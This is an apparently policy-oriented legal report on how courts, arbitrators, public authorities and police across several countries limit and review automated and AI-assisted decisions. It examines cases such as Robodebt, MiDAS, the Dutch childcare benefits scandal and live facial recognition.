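| Scheduling, transcription, translation, anonymising judgments | Widely permitted, often with a human check | India's draft allows all four |
| Finding case law | Widely permitted if the judge verifies it | Colombia and Gujarat allow it |
| Summarising documents | Permitted in several places, but disputed when the summary covers evidence | India's draft allows document summaries; Gujarat bars AI from assessing evidence |
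| Drafting reasons | Disputed | Opperman lists drafting support among the generally accepted uses; Gujarat bars substantive drafting |
| Scoring a defendant's risk | Disputed | Wisconsin allows it as one factor; India's draft bans it |
| Suggesting the outcome | Disputed | India's draft would treat the output as advice; Colombian judges may not ask a general-purpose chatbot |
| Weighing evidence, interpreting the law, deciding | Reserved to the judge | Italy and Colombia |

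### Does the line between drafting and deciding hold?

Opperman found no case in Britain, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had expressly left the reasoning or the outcome to AI. She did find a common distinction between AI as an assistant, which judges may use if they check its work, and AI as a decision-maker. Her main example of an assistant is ChatGPT, which Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal used to summarise an area of law while writing a judgment and called "jolly useful".

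The distinction is easy to apply to Birss, who could verify the summary, but harder to apply to a judge who receives a complete draft. In many countries, though, judges already sign opinions that their law clerks have drafted, without telling the parties who wrote which paragraph. A Canadian Judicial Council rule, which Sookman (2026) reproduces in extracts from a Quebec judgment, forbids judges to delegate the power to decide to either an assistant or a computer program, whatever the program's capabilities. If a judge can read a clerk's draft, think it through and properly adopt it, it isn't obvious why the same judge may not adopt a machine's.

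A judge can ask a clerk why a draft leaves out a witness's evidence, and the clerk, who has normally read the file, can honestly explain what happened. A language model can also answer, but its answer may not describe how it produced the text. A clerk works for the court and owes it secrecy, whereas using a commercial chatbot may send confidential material to a company. Two clerks produce only a few drafts a week, which a judge has time to read. A model could produce a draft for every case on the list overnight, and a judge under pressure to clear the list would have a strong reason to read less.

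Summarising evidence for a judge can influence a decision more than drafting does, so what the judge has read may matter more than who wrote the text. Suppose software reduces a 900-page criminal file to ten pages and leaves out a neighbour's statement that supports the defendant's alibi. A judge who reads only the summary will weigh the evidence personally and write every word of the judgment, but without the statement that might have led to an acquittal. A judge who reads the whole file and then lets software draft an uncontroversial section on procedure gives up very little.

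Writing is also part of how many judges decide. A conclusion that seemed right at the hearing can be impossible to justify on paper, and the judge then changes it. A judge who starts from a machine's fluent draft is less likely to notice that the conclusion can't be justified. This is a reason for judges to write at least the central reasoning themselves, as Gujarat's policy requires. Who writes the background facts or the history of the case matters much less.

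The distinction can therefore guide a conscientious judge, who knows whether the view in the judgment is his or her own, but it is much harder for anyone else to enforce. As Webber Wentzel points out, South African judges' deliberations are confidential, and courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is convincing evidence to the contrary. Most of that evidence would be in the judge's confidential drafts. Even in *FJL v TGO*, where the errors were undisputed, Opperman could offer only a plausible explanation.

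A duty to disclose AI use would help. Guidance in England and Wales doesn't generally require judges to describe their preparatory work, including any use of AI, and under New Zealand's guidance, judges there need not disclose that they used a chatbot. Council of Europe guidelines, by contrast, recognise a right to know which parts of a ruling AI assisted. Media reports suggest that South Africa's draft policy would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI.

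Colombia seems to have a binding rule that obliges judges to disclose their use of AI, although Webber Wentzel knows of no such rule anywhere. According to the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, judges there have a legal duty to tell the parties that they used an AI tool, why they needed it, what its limits are and where its results appear in the decision.

Disclosure still depends on the judge's honesty, and a judge who has copied a ruling from a machine has the most reason to conceal it. A court could run its own AI system and log when the judge opened the evidence and when the judge asked for a draft, which would show whether the draft came first. The log would also reveal a good deal about how the judge thinks, so giving litigants access to it would weaken the confidentiality that protects judges from outside pressure. A disciplinary body could perhaps inspect the log in private when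 there is a serious complaint.

### When the parties can choose

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have someone they have chosen settle it privately instead of going to court. The arbitrator's power comes from that agreement, so the parties can accept more automation than a court could impose on them. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. The software analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and signs the final version.

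This puts a human in the loop, partly because some countries, including France for domestic arbitration, allow only a natural person to be an arbitrator. The reviewer could end up approving decisions without checking them, as easily as in a benefits office. But two building companies that knowingly choose a quick, cheap procedure for a dispute about an unpaid invoice are entitled to give up some protection, a choice that a criminal defendant never gets. This argument is weaker if a small subcontractor agreed only because the main contractor's standard terms required it.

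The Quebec Superior Court had to decide what happens when the parties have not agreed to any automation. An association of care homes and one of its members had a dispute with a public health authority. The judgment, *Jugement sur demande en annulation d'une sentence arbitrale* (2026), records that the arbitrator dismissed their case in August 2025 because of the time limits in the agreed dispute procedure. The award cited a scholarly article and several decisions to show that such time limits are valid, but none of the authorities on which the arbitrator based his own reasoning existed.

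The court annulled the award in April 2026, which Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the first publicly reported annulment for AI-generated reasoning. The health authority had argued that the court needed an expert witness to conclude that AI was involved. The judge thought the invented references were enough to prove it on the balance of probabilities. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. Administrative Law Matters treats this as a basic rule about delegation, because the parties had appointed the arbitrator, not ChatGPT.

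The invented references show that the arbitrator didn't check his sources, but they don't quite show that a machine chose the outcome. He might have decided for himself that the claim was too late and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases, much as the Colombian judge consulted ChatGPT after reaching his decision. The Quebec court's second reason doesn't depend on whether a machine chose the outcome. Because the invented cases were central to the reasoning, a party could reasonably believe that a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

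The court was also more cautious than India's. In Sookman's extracts, the judge accepted that an award might survive if the use of AI had been minimal or had concerned a less important issue, and that an appeal court might uphold a correct decision despite a flaw in how it was made. That seems a better rule than voiding every decision that contains any invented material, because it considers how the error affected the parties.

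If the care homes and the health authority had chosen an AI arbitrator with human sign-off, neither could have complained that software wrote the draft, but either could still have complained that the person who signed it had missed the invented law in it.

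## Which decisions may a public authority automate?

Two companies can agree to let software settle a dispute over an unpaid invoice, but taxpayers cannot choose their tax office, so lawmakers have to decide in advance which official decisions software may take alone. Many legal systems start by distinguishing rule-bound decisions, which software may take, from discretionary ones, which they leave to officials.

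### A late-filing penalty and a hardship waiver

Suppose a tax law requires anyone who files a return after 31 January to pay a £100 penalty, but allows the tax office to waive the penalty if paying it would cause serious hardship.

A program can impose a penalty for filing a tax return late. It checks whether the taxpayer had to file, compares the date the return arrived with the deadline, and sends a notice if the return was late. Two officials given the same dates would have to reach the same result, and neither could waive the penalty out of sympathy.

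Suppose the law says that a tax office "may" waive a late-filing penalty in cases of serious hardship. A self-employed cleaner filed in March because her mother was dying in January. She has £900 in the bank and owes £850 in rent. An official first has to judge whether her hardship is serious, although the law gives no threshold. Even if it is, the word "may" leaves the official a choice. One official might waive the penalty, while another might offer instalments because she also filed late last year, and both could be acting lawfully. A program could decide her case only if somebody had already fixed how little money counts as hardship and how much an earlier late return matters, which would replace the official's discretion with a fixed rule.

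The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission Australian federal laws, gives other examples of judgment, such as deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts. It warns that Senate committees will look for automation that "fetters" a discretion, meaning it applies fixed criteria to cases the authority should decide on their merits. The rule against fettering predates government computing. English courts let an authority adopt a policy on waivers, for example, but it must still listen to anyone with something new to say.

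Legislators can also turn a discretionary decision into a mandatory one. German tax offices *may* add a surcharge when a return is late, but with a few exceptions they *must* add one if the return arrives more than 14 months after the end of the tax year. The 2016 reform that introduced this duty also allowed fully automated tax assessments. Taking discretion out of a law makes it easier to automate, but it may also leave nobody with the power to accept a taxpayer's good excuse.

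### How national laws divide the work

Germany has the most explicit rule. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for assessment.

"Room for assessment" covers only cases in which the courts defer to an authority's own judgment, such as the grading of an exam. German courts usually interpret a vague word like "hardship" themselves and treat only one answer as correct. If the law said that the tax office *must* waive the penalty in cases of serious hardship, section 35a might not stop parliament from automating the waiver, even though the cleaner's case would be just as hard to judge.

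German law has a separate safeguard for unusual cases. An authority that automates its decisions must still consider relevant facts supplied by the person concerned that the automated procedure would miss. Tax offices may issue a fully automated assessment only if there is no reason for an official to handle the case, such as an entry in the box for additional information. The cleaner could get an official to read her return by typing a sentence there. A separate provision on social benefits contains a similar condition but doesn't expressly exclude discretionary decisions from automation. This omission is odd because many benefit decisions involve discretion and the people affected have little money in reserve.

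Other parts of the German Act are changing, including its section on electronic documents. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the German states, cites a new version of that section that applies from July 2027. Austria may go further. A government proposal that had reached Parliament by June 2026 would add fully automated decisions and applications by chatbot to the country's general law of administrative procedure.

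In France, whether an authority may automate a decision depends on the software as well as the decision itself. In its ruling 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council allowed authorities to base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm, provided that they had defined its rules and criteria in advance. It barred them from relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and validation, because an authority must be able to explain to people, in detail and intelligibly, how the program processed their case. Anyone who appeals to the authority is also entitled to a new decision that doesn't rest on the algorithm alone.

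The French penalty program would clearly be allowed, but a machine-learning model that kept adjusting its criteria for hardship after each waiver would not. It is less clear whether an authority could use a model that it trained on past waivers and then froze. The ban on systems that revise their own rules may not cover such a model, but the authority would still have to explain it in detail, which could be just as hard.

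Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, developed its principles on automated decisions in 2019, in disputes over a program that assigned newly recruited teachers to schools. Some teachers had to move to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted, and nobody could explain why. The court held that people must be able to know and understand the algorithm, that it must not discriminate, and that it may not be the only source of the decision, so a person must be able to check, confirm or refute the result.

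The Council of State also saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to rule-bound decisions. So in Italy, a program could help with the cleaner's waiver, but even the fixed penalty needs a person who could refute it. The court's principle doesn't settle whether that person must look at every notice or only be available when a taxpayer complains. Law 132 of 2025, the statute that reserves judicial decisions for judges, now adds that public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions and that a person remains solely responsible for them. A simple program that compares two dates probably isn't AI, so for the penalty the court's principle still matters more than the statute.

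Sweden is much more permissive. Since July 2018, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed one official to make a decision, several officials to make it together, or an authority to make it automatically. The Act doesn't exclude discretionary decisions, and in 2022 parliament extended the option of automation to many municipal decisions. No general provision forbids automating a waiver like the cleaner's, but an authority must still investigate each case adequately and give reasons, which makes such a waiver hard to automate in practice. The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions does little to change this, because it has an exception for those that national law authorises.

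Canada's federal government gives more weight to a decision's effects on people. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, departments use a questionnaire to assign each system one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, where the effects are modest and reversible, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The government kept this scale when it revised the directive in June 2025.

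The Canadian approach depends on a decision's impact and the German one on whether the law leaves discretion, so they can give opposite results. Under the Canadian approach, a department could probably automate the waiver of a £100 penalty, which is discretionary but matters little. Cancelling a disability pension would need a person even if the statute left no choice once the facts were clear. This makes sense if the purpose of a human decision-maker is to prevent serious harm, but less sense if it is to let people put their case, because someone facing a £100 penalty also has a case to put. Departments also assess their own systems, and a department that wants to automate has a reason to rate the impact as modest.

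### Does a decision need a mind?

The waiver has a real counterpart in Australia. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 of interest. His accountants asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer spoke to Pintarich, then typed some details into a template and had a letter sent without reading it. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a sum "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich paid on time. The office then told him the letter was a mistake, and later agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

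In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the tax office's letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two held that the tax office had not decided to cancel the interest. A decision generally needs a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and the officer had never reached one. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel that much interest.

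Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision usually involves both elements, but thought a person can make one without consciously engaging with it, or make one that differs from what they intended. Nothing about the letter should have alerted Pintarich to a mistake. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal was too unlikely to succeed, as Campbell reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (2018).

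The majority's view protects public money from careless typing errors, but people who receive an official letter have to worry about what an officer they may never have met was thinking. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that the tax office takes the ruling to mean that cancelling interest requires both a mental process and communication, and describes this position as troubling. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, thinks the case raises the question of whether traditional doctrines still suit the digital age. If a refusal letter likewise came from a program that nobody had consulted, a court might find that the taxpayer had no decision to challenge.

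The same difficulty has arisen with fixed penalties. In 2017 a British tax tribunal cancelled penalties for a late company tax return because a computer had imposed them and the statute required an officer to do so, even though the decision required no judgement. Parliament reversed this result in the Finance Act 2020, which lets the tax authority use a computer for tasks that earlier statutes had assigned to an officer, and applied the change to past penalties.

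Australia's usual solution is a legal fiction that treats a program's decisions as those of a responsible person. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells officials that a system needs express authority in legislation before it makes decisions, and that the legislation should name the responsible person by title. By 2024, federal statutes contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions, as Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) note in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate. These provisions remove the doubt about whether a decision exists, but they don't add any human consideration of the case.

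### Writing discretion down in advance

An authority can also exercise a discretion once, for everybody. When a tax return is more than three months late, British law lets the tax authority charge £10 a day for up to 90 days if it "decides" to do so. In 2016 the Court of Appeal held that the authority had decided this for all such taxpayers when it adopted a general policy six years earlier, so no official had to consider each taxpayer individually.

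A 2026 Australian bill allowed the chief executive of the agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) to use computer programs for listed types of decision, including some that involve discretion or evaluation. The scheme pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities and spends more than A$50 billion a year. According to Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the agency processes over 660,000 claims a day, which it says staff couldn't do by hand. The scheme's website announced in August that Parliament had passed the bill (NDIS, 2026).

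To automate a discretionary decision, the chief executive must first publish an instrument that works like a decision tree. It lists circumstances that a computer can establish objectively and the outcome that must always follow from each. It also has to match how the chief executive would decide. For example, the agency might automatically approve a piece of equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the claimant's existing plan. Any case that doesn't fit the listed circumstances goes to a person.

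The hardship waiver could work the same way. The tax office might always grant one to people whose only income is a subsistence benefit, always refuse one to people with more than £100,000 in savings, and send everybody else to an official. The cleaner's case would go to an official, who would have more time for it because officials no longer handled the easy cases.

The Parliament of Australia's memorandum concludes that this doesn't automate "truly discretionary" circumstances. That is convincing only if nobody in a listed category could deserve a different answer. A man with £110,000 in savings may need all of it next week for his daughter's surgery, but the program will refuse him without taking that into account. An official applying the same policy would at least have to listen to him. A rule that "always" applies does less harm when the automatic answer is yes, because a claimant rarely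 suffers from getting the equipment too easily.

Brennan and her co-authors, of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, know of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorises the automation of discretionary decisions. They recommend a general ban, except for decisions that clearly benefit the person. They also complained that every example in the original memorandum was a rejected claim. The revised memorandum includes the equipment approval.

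Their most practical objection is about how wrong decisions are corrected. The chief executive may replace a computer's decision that isn't "correct or preferable", but may not delegate this power to staff. Even if the program got only one claim in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would have 66 errors a day to correct. Claimants have the same rights of review as they would against a human decision, but to use them they must know that something went wrong and be able to pursue it. The chief executive must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the law allows. Failing to do so doesn't invalidate the program's decisions, though they can still be invalid for other reasons.

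The government left the new method for planning each person's support off the initial list of decisions that may be automated because the details weren't ready. The minister can add other types of decision later, and the government is considering automatic checks of applicants' age and residence.

Under that method, a person can take part in a decision without deciding anything. Brennan and colleagues describe a plan under which trained staff would interview a disabled person and enter the answers into an assessment tool called I-CAN. Staff could no longer change the resulting funding, and could only request a new assessment with different inputs. The agency denied that this was an automated system, since people would carry out the assessments. Assessors must also accept the results of a similar tool for older Australians, introduced in 2024, and people had requested 834 reviews by March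 2026. An interviewer may notice much that the questions don't cover, but this helps the claimant only if somebody can act on it.

### What people did in four failures

Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to compare the income that welfare recipients had reported with an average calculated from tax office records. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods. The scheme had looked like a clear case for automation because its decisions seemed to be arithmetic.

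Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The software averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, the software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she receives a demand for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

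Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. The government removed most of that work and told recipients to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they didn't, the department relied on the average. Its interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The department unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

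The calculation followed fixed rules, but the software applied a different rule from the one in the statute. Officers had been supplying the missing facts about when people earned their money, and averages replaced those facts.

The royal commission called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The government didn't give the Attorney-General the task of developing one until July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own proposal, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, and pointed out that the framework still didn't exist. A narrower duty to be open about automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on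 automated decision making* (2026).

Michigan's unemployment agency made some of the same mistakes, but its accusations were more serious. From October 2013 its system, MiDAS, compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people hadn't worked. It sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire about any discrepancy, often to online accounts they no longer checked. If they didn't answer in about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the money involved, so somebody who had received US$5,000 could owe US$25,000, including repayment, before interest.

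Fraud requires intent, and whether someone meant to deceive is a hard question of fact even for a court. MiDAS treated a ticked box or a failure to reply as proof of intent. The state later reviewed the determinations made up to August 2015 and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which people had played some part.

The comparison suggests that human involvement helped, but the state hadn't divided the cases at random, and staff may have received cases that were more likely to involve fraud. An error rate of 44% is also far too high for accusations of fraud. The staff worked with the same poor data and questionnaires, so "some human involvement" did not mean that anybody had spoken to the claimant. Michigan eventually settled a class action for US$20 million.

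The Dutch tax authority kept people involved throughout its checks on applications for childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score the applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The reviewers couldn't see why the model had picked an application, so they had to search the file for the suspected problem.

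If a parent who had received €10,000 in benefits couldn't prove they had paid a €500 contribution, the Dutch tax authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. Thousands of families fell into debt, and some children went into foster care. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

For years, officials and the country's highest administrative court had treated full repayment as required by law. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the law allowed officials to demand a proportionate sum instead. Human decision-makers had therefore had discretion all along but believed they had none. Software contributed to the scandal by selecting people unfairly, but removing it would have left the harsh interpretation of the law in place.

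SyRI, another Dutch system, combined tax, benefits, housing and other data from several public bodies to find addresses with a higher risk of fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the addresses the software flagged. The ministry then sent risk reports to the agencies involved, which decided whether to investigate.

Several civil society groups and two individuals sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state hadn't disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court couldn't verify how the system worked, and people had no way of knowing that a report about them existed. The court didn't decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. It didn't need to, because human analysts couldn't make the system transparent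 to people outside it.

### Where rule-bound decisions need judgment

A law may fix the outcome once the facts are known, but somebody has to establish them. For example, a taxpayer may say that she submitted her return at 11.50 p.m. on 31 January and that the website crashed, while the server recorded it at 12.04 a.m. A program that issues penalties automatically relies on the server's record, but an official could check whether other people had reported the same problem that night.

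Even when a rule is clear, the facts it applies to may be estimates. Under French tax law, a swimming pool raises the tax on a property. Since 2021, tax offices have used software to look for undeclared pools in aerial photographs. Press reports put its margin of error at 30%, partly because it mistook solar panels for pools. The tax authority uses the results to select properties for a closer look. If it sent out tax bills directly from the results, the decisions would still be rule-bound, but many homeowners would be taxed because their solar panels had been mistaken for pools.

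Even routine calculations can go wrong on a large scale. According to Brennan and colleagues, Australia's audit office estimated that the system for calculating pension rates had underpaid people by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. A correct formula produces the wrong pension if the record of someone's savings is out of date, and staff who check only the arithmetic won't notice the error.

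Turning a rule into code also involves interpretation. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to write programs enforcing a speed limit, using sensor data from a real commute of about an hour. Every programmer had the car's recorded speed and the legal limit, but some of their programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide how much to allow for measurement error, and whether ten seconds of speeding was one offence or ten. The statute didn't cover these questions, because police officers and courts had always settled them as they arose.

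A programmer automating the late-filing penalty would have to make similar choices, such as whether a return filed on Monday is late when 31 January falls on a Sunday, or whether a return that arrives on time with a page missing counts as filed. The programmer's answers apply to every taxpayer, few of whom will know that anyone made a choice, whereas an official's mistake affects one taxpayer, who may win an appeal. The Italian Council of State responded to this problem by treating the algorithm as an administrative rule that judges can review like any other. That seems right, but it helps only if the authority discloses the rule and someone can afford to challenge it.

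The law can also change while the software stays the same. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework cancels the benefits of jobseekers who repeatedly fail to meet their obligations. In April 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had unlawfully ended the income support of 964 people during that time.

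## What must police officers check or decide themselves?

Police officers can't undo a stop, whereas a government that wrongly cuts off income support can at least repay it. On 23 February 2024, a camera near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, to a face on a police watchlist. The face belonged to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Holgate and Farbey (2026), the judges in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, record that the officers doubted Thompson was the wanted man. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

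The police officers in the loop suspected that the alert was wrong. But it gave them the reason they would otherwise have needed to stop Thompson, and the burden of proof shifted to him, so he had to give them a reason to let him go.

Mistakes like this are hard to correct afterwards. A benefits officer can ask for another document and wait a week, but a person flagged by a camera will be gone within a minute. People can't give their side until officers have stopped them. They may never learn that software picked them out, because police keep many of their methods secret and people who are questioned and released rarely go to court. Any human protection therefore has to come before the police act.

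In *O'Hara*, a 1996 case from Northern Ireland, the House of Lords held that an officer who arrests someone on suspicion must personally hold that suspicion, and that an order from a superior isn't enough. But O'Hara's arrest was lawful even though the officer knew little beyond what he had been told in a briefing. By analogy, an officer shouldn't arrest a man merely because of a facial recognition alert, but a strong match and a quick look at his face might well give her reasonable grounds.

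### The data protection rule for police

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, covers police work on crime. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision.

Article 11 has no exceptions for contracts or consent, which makes sense because a suspect can hardly consent freely. A law that authorises automation must also give people at least the right to human intervention. The GDPR lets each legislature decide whether to grant that right, so a suspect has a firmer legal guarantee than a benefits claimant. However, the right is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a decision has been made. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

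Britain wrote the directive into the Data Protection Act 2018 and in February 2026 loosened the rule on automated decisions for police, much as it did for other organisations. To automate a decision based on sensitive data, such as the facial measurements a camera system uses to identify people, the police need the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. They can withhold safeguards such as human intervention on request if these would, for example, obstruct an investigation, but somebody must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. British police could therefore make some automated decisions in secret and have a person review them only afterwards.

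### Why an accurate search can produce mostly false matches

Suppose a million people walk through a station in a week, and the police want 100 of them. A camera system recognises 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 1,000 people. The officers get about 1,090 alerts, of which 90 are right. If they stop everyone the system flags, about eleven in every twelve will be the wrong person.

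In general, let *p* be the share of passers-by whom the police want, *s* the share of those people whom the system recognises, and *f* the share of everybody else whom it wrongly flags. The chance that an alert is right is then:

*p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)*

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces far more false alerts than correct ones. If better software wrongly flags only one person in 100,000, there are about 10 false alerts, and 90% of all alerts are right. But if the police then move it to a station where only one wanted person passes in the week, they can expect 0.9 correct alerts and 10 false ones, and the share of correct alerts falls back to 8%.

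The Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That was ten false alerts, in a year when its live facial recognition cameras led to hundreds of arrests. The British Transport Police then tried the technology at busy London stations. The campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the cameras scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. That is also a false alert rate of 0.0003%. A single alert proves little about the software, but the contrast is consistent with the arithmetic. An officer sees the same kind of alert in both places and can't tell from the screen how likely it is to be correct.

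### Five wrong matches out of six

The EU screens air passengers in a similar way. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking records, including itineraries, payment details and contact information, to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the records with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's version of the scheme, and the country's constitutional court referred ten questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

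The resulting judgment, the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six of the software's matches proved wrong when officials reviewed them individually. It didn't think this made the system unsuitable, because the software had also found passengers who did present a risk. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly, so human review is part of what makes the scheme lawful.

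The Court said that an official at the unit must individually review every positive match, whether it comes from a database or from the criteria. The unit may pass on a passenger's name only if the official finds a reasonable suspicion that the passenger is involved in terrorism or serious crime, and the match does not look discriminatory. The police or other authority that receives the name may not take an adverse decision only because of the automated result, and must prefer the official's conclusion where the two differ. Member states must give officials clear, objective criteria for the review, and units must document their reviews so that they can be checked later.

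Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue, though the authority doesn't have to show them the criteria at that stage. A court that hears the case must be able to examine everything, including the criteria.

The Court also excluded self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. The directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, and criteria that the system itself rewrites don't fit that description. The Court added that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had produced a match, which could make the individual review redundant. An official who doesn't know why the software picked a passenger has nothing specific to confirm or reject. This concern about review would apply almost as well to an opaque model with fixed criteria,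 but the Court's wording covers only systems that modify themselves.

The figure of five in six counts the matches that reviewers rejected. Reviewers thought the rest worth examining further, but those people weren't necessarily criminals, so the share of innocent people among the matches was probably higher than five in six. Nobody knows how many dangerous passengers the reviewers dismissed by mistake.

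Verfassungsblog (2023) criticises the Court for not explaining how many false positives would be too many. If reviewers can make a system lawful when five in six matches are wrong, it isn't clear why they couldn't when 99 in 100 are wrong. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, the digital rights network EDRi similarly objects that the Court tolerates error-prone suspicion as long as a manual review follows. The complaint has some force because the review is itself intrusive. To clear an innocent passenger, an official has to study where she went, with whom, and how she paid.

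### What the AI Act forbids

The AI Act has banned some policing uses of AI since February 2025, and the delay to its duties for high-risk systems doesn't affect these bans. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. This ban doesn't apply to software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

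It is illegal for a police force to score every young man in a town by his age, address, debts and relatives and send officers to visit the twenty with the highest scores, even if a detective reads every file first. The word "solely" in the ban refers to what the prediction is based on, not to who takes the final decision. But if the force has found a man's fingerprints at two burglaries, it may use software to help judge whether he also committed a third. Software that predicts which streets burglars will target generally falls outside the ban, because it doesn't assess a particular person.

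The word "solely" weakens the rule because it is unclear how much factual evidence takes a prediction outside it. A force might add a single police report that mentions the man and argue that the prediction no longer rests on profiling alone.

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in Durham shows how hard it can be to draw this line. HART rated people whom the police had already arrested, so officers had some grounds for suspicion. It combined 509 decision trees, which used 34 pieces of information, mostly about the person's criminal history but also including age, sex and postcode. Suspects rated as moderate risks could join a rehabilitation programme and avoid prosecution if they completed it, while those rated high could not. In a validation test, the tool put about 63% of people in the right one of its three categories.

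HART's designers tuned it to avoid rating dangerous people as low risks, which meant rating some other people too high. That is a defensible choice for a police force, but a custody officer who didn't know about it would read "high" as a neutral estimate. The AI Act doesn't bind Durham's police, who have since stopped using the tool. In the EU, a tool like this would probably count as a high-risk system rather than a prohibited one, because a criminal record consists partly of verifiable facts. A defence lawyer could reply that those facts concern old crimes, and that predicting a new one is still profiling.

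Police may use live facial recognition in public places only where strictly necessary to find particular victims or missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They may use it only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted individuals, and only where national law allows it. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. Nobody may base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

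An EU police force therefore needs one human decision before the camera goes on and another after the alert. London's practice would probably not meet the first requirement. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists watchlists of more than 16,800 people used on ordinary shopping streets in January, and senior officers, not judges, approve the deployments.

From December 2027, Article 14(5) requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric match, but lawmakers may waive this rule in policing, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A waiver would remove the safeguard where a false match does the most damage. The argument for allowing one is that a suspect may get away while officers wait for the second reviewer.

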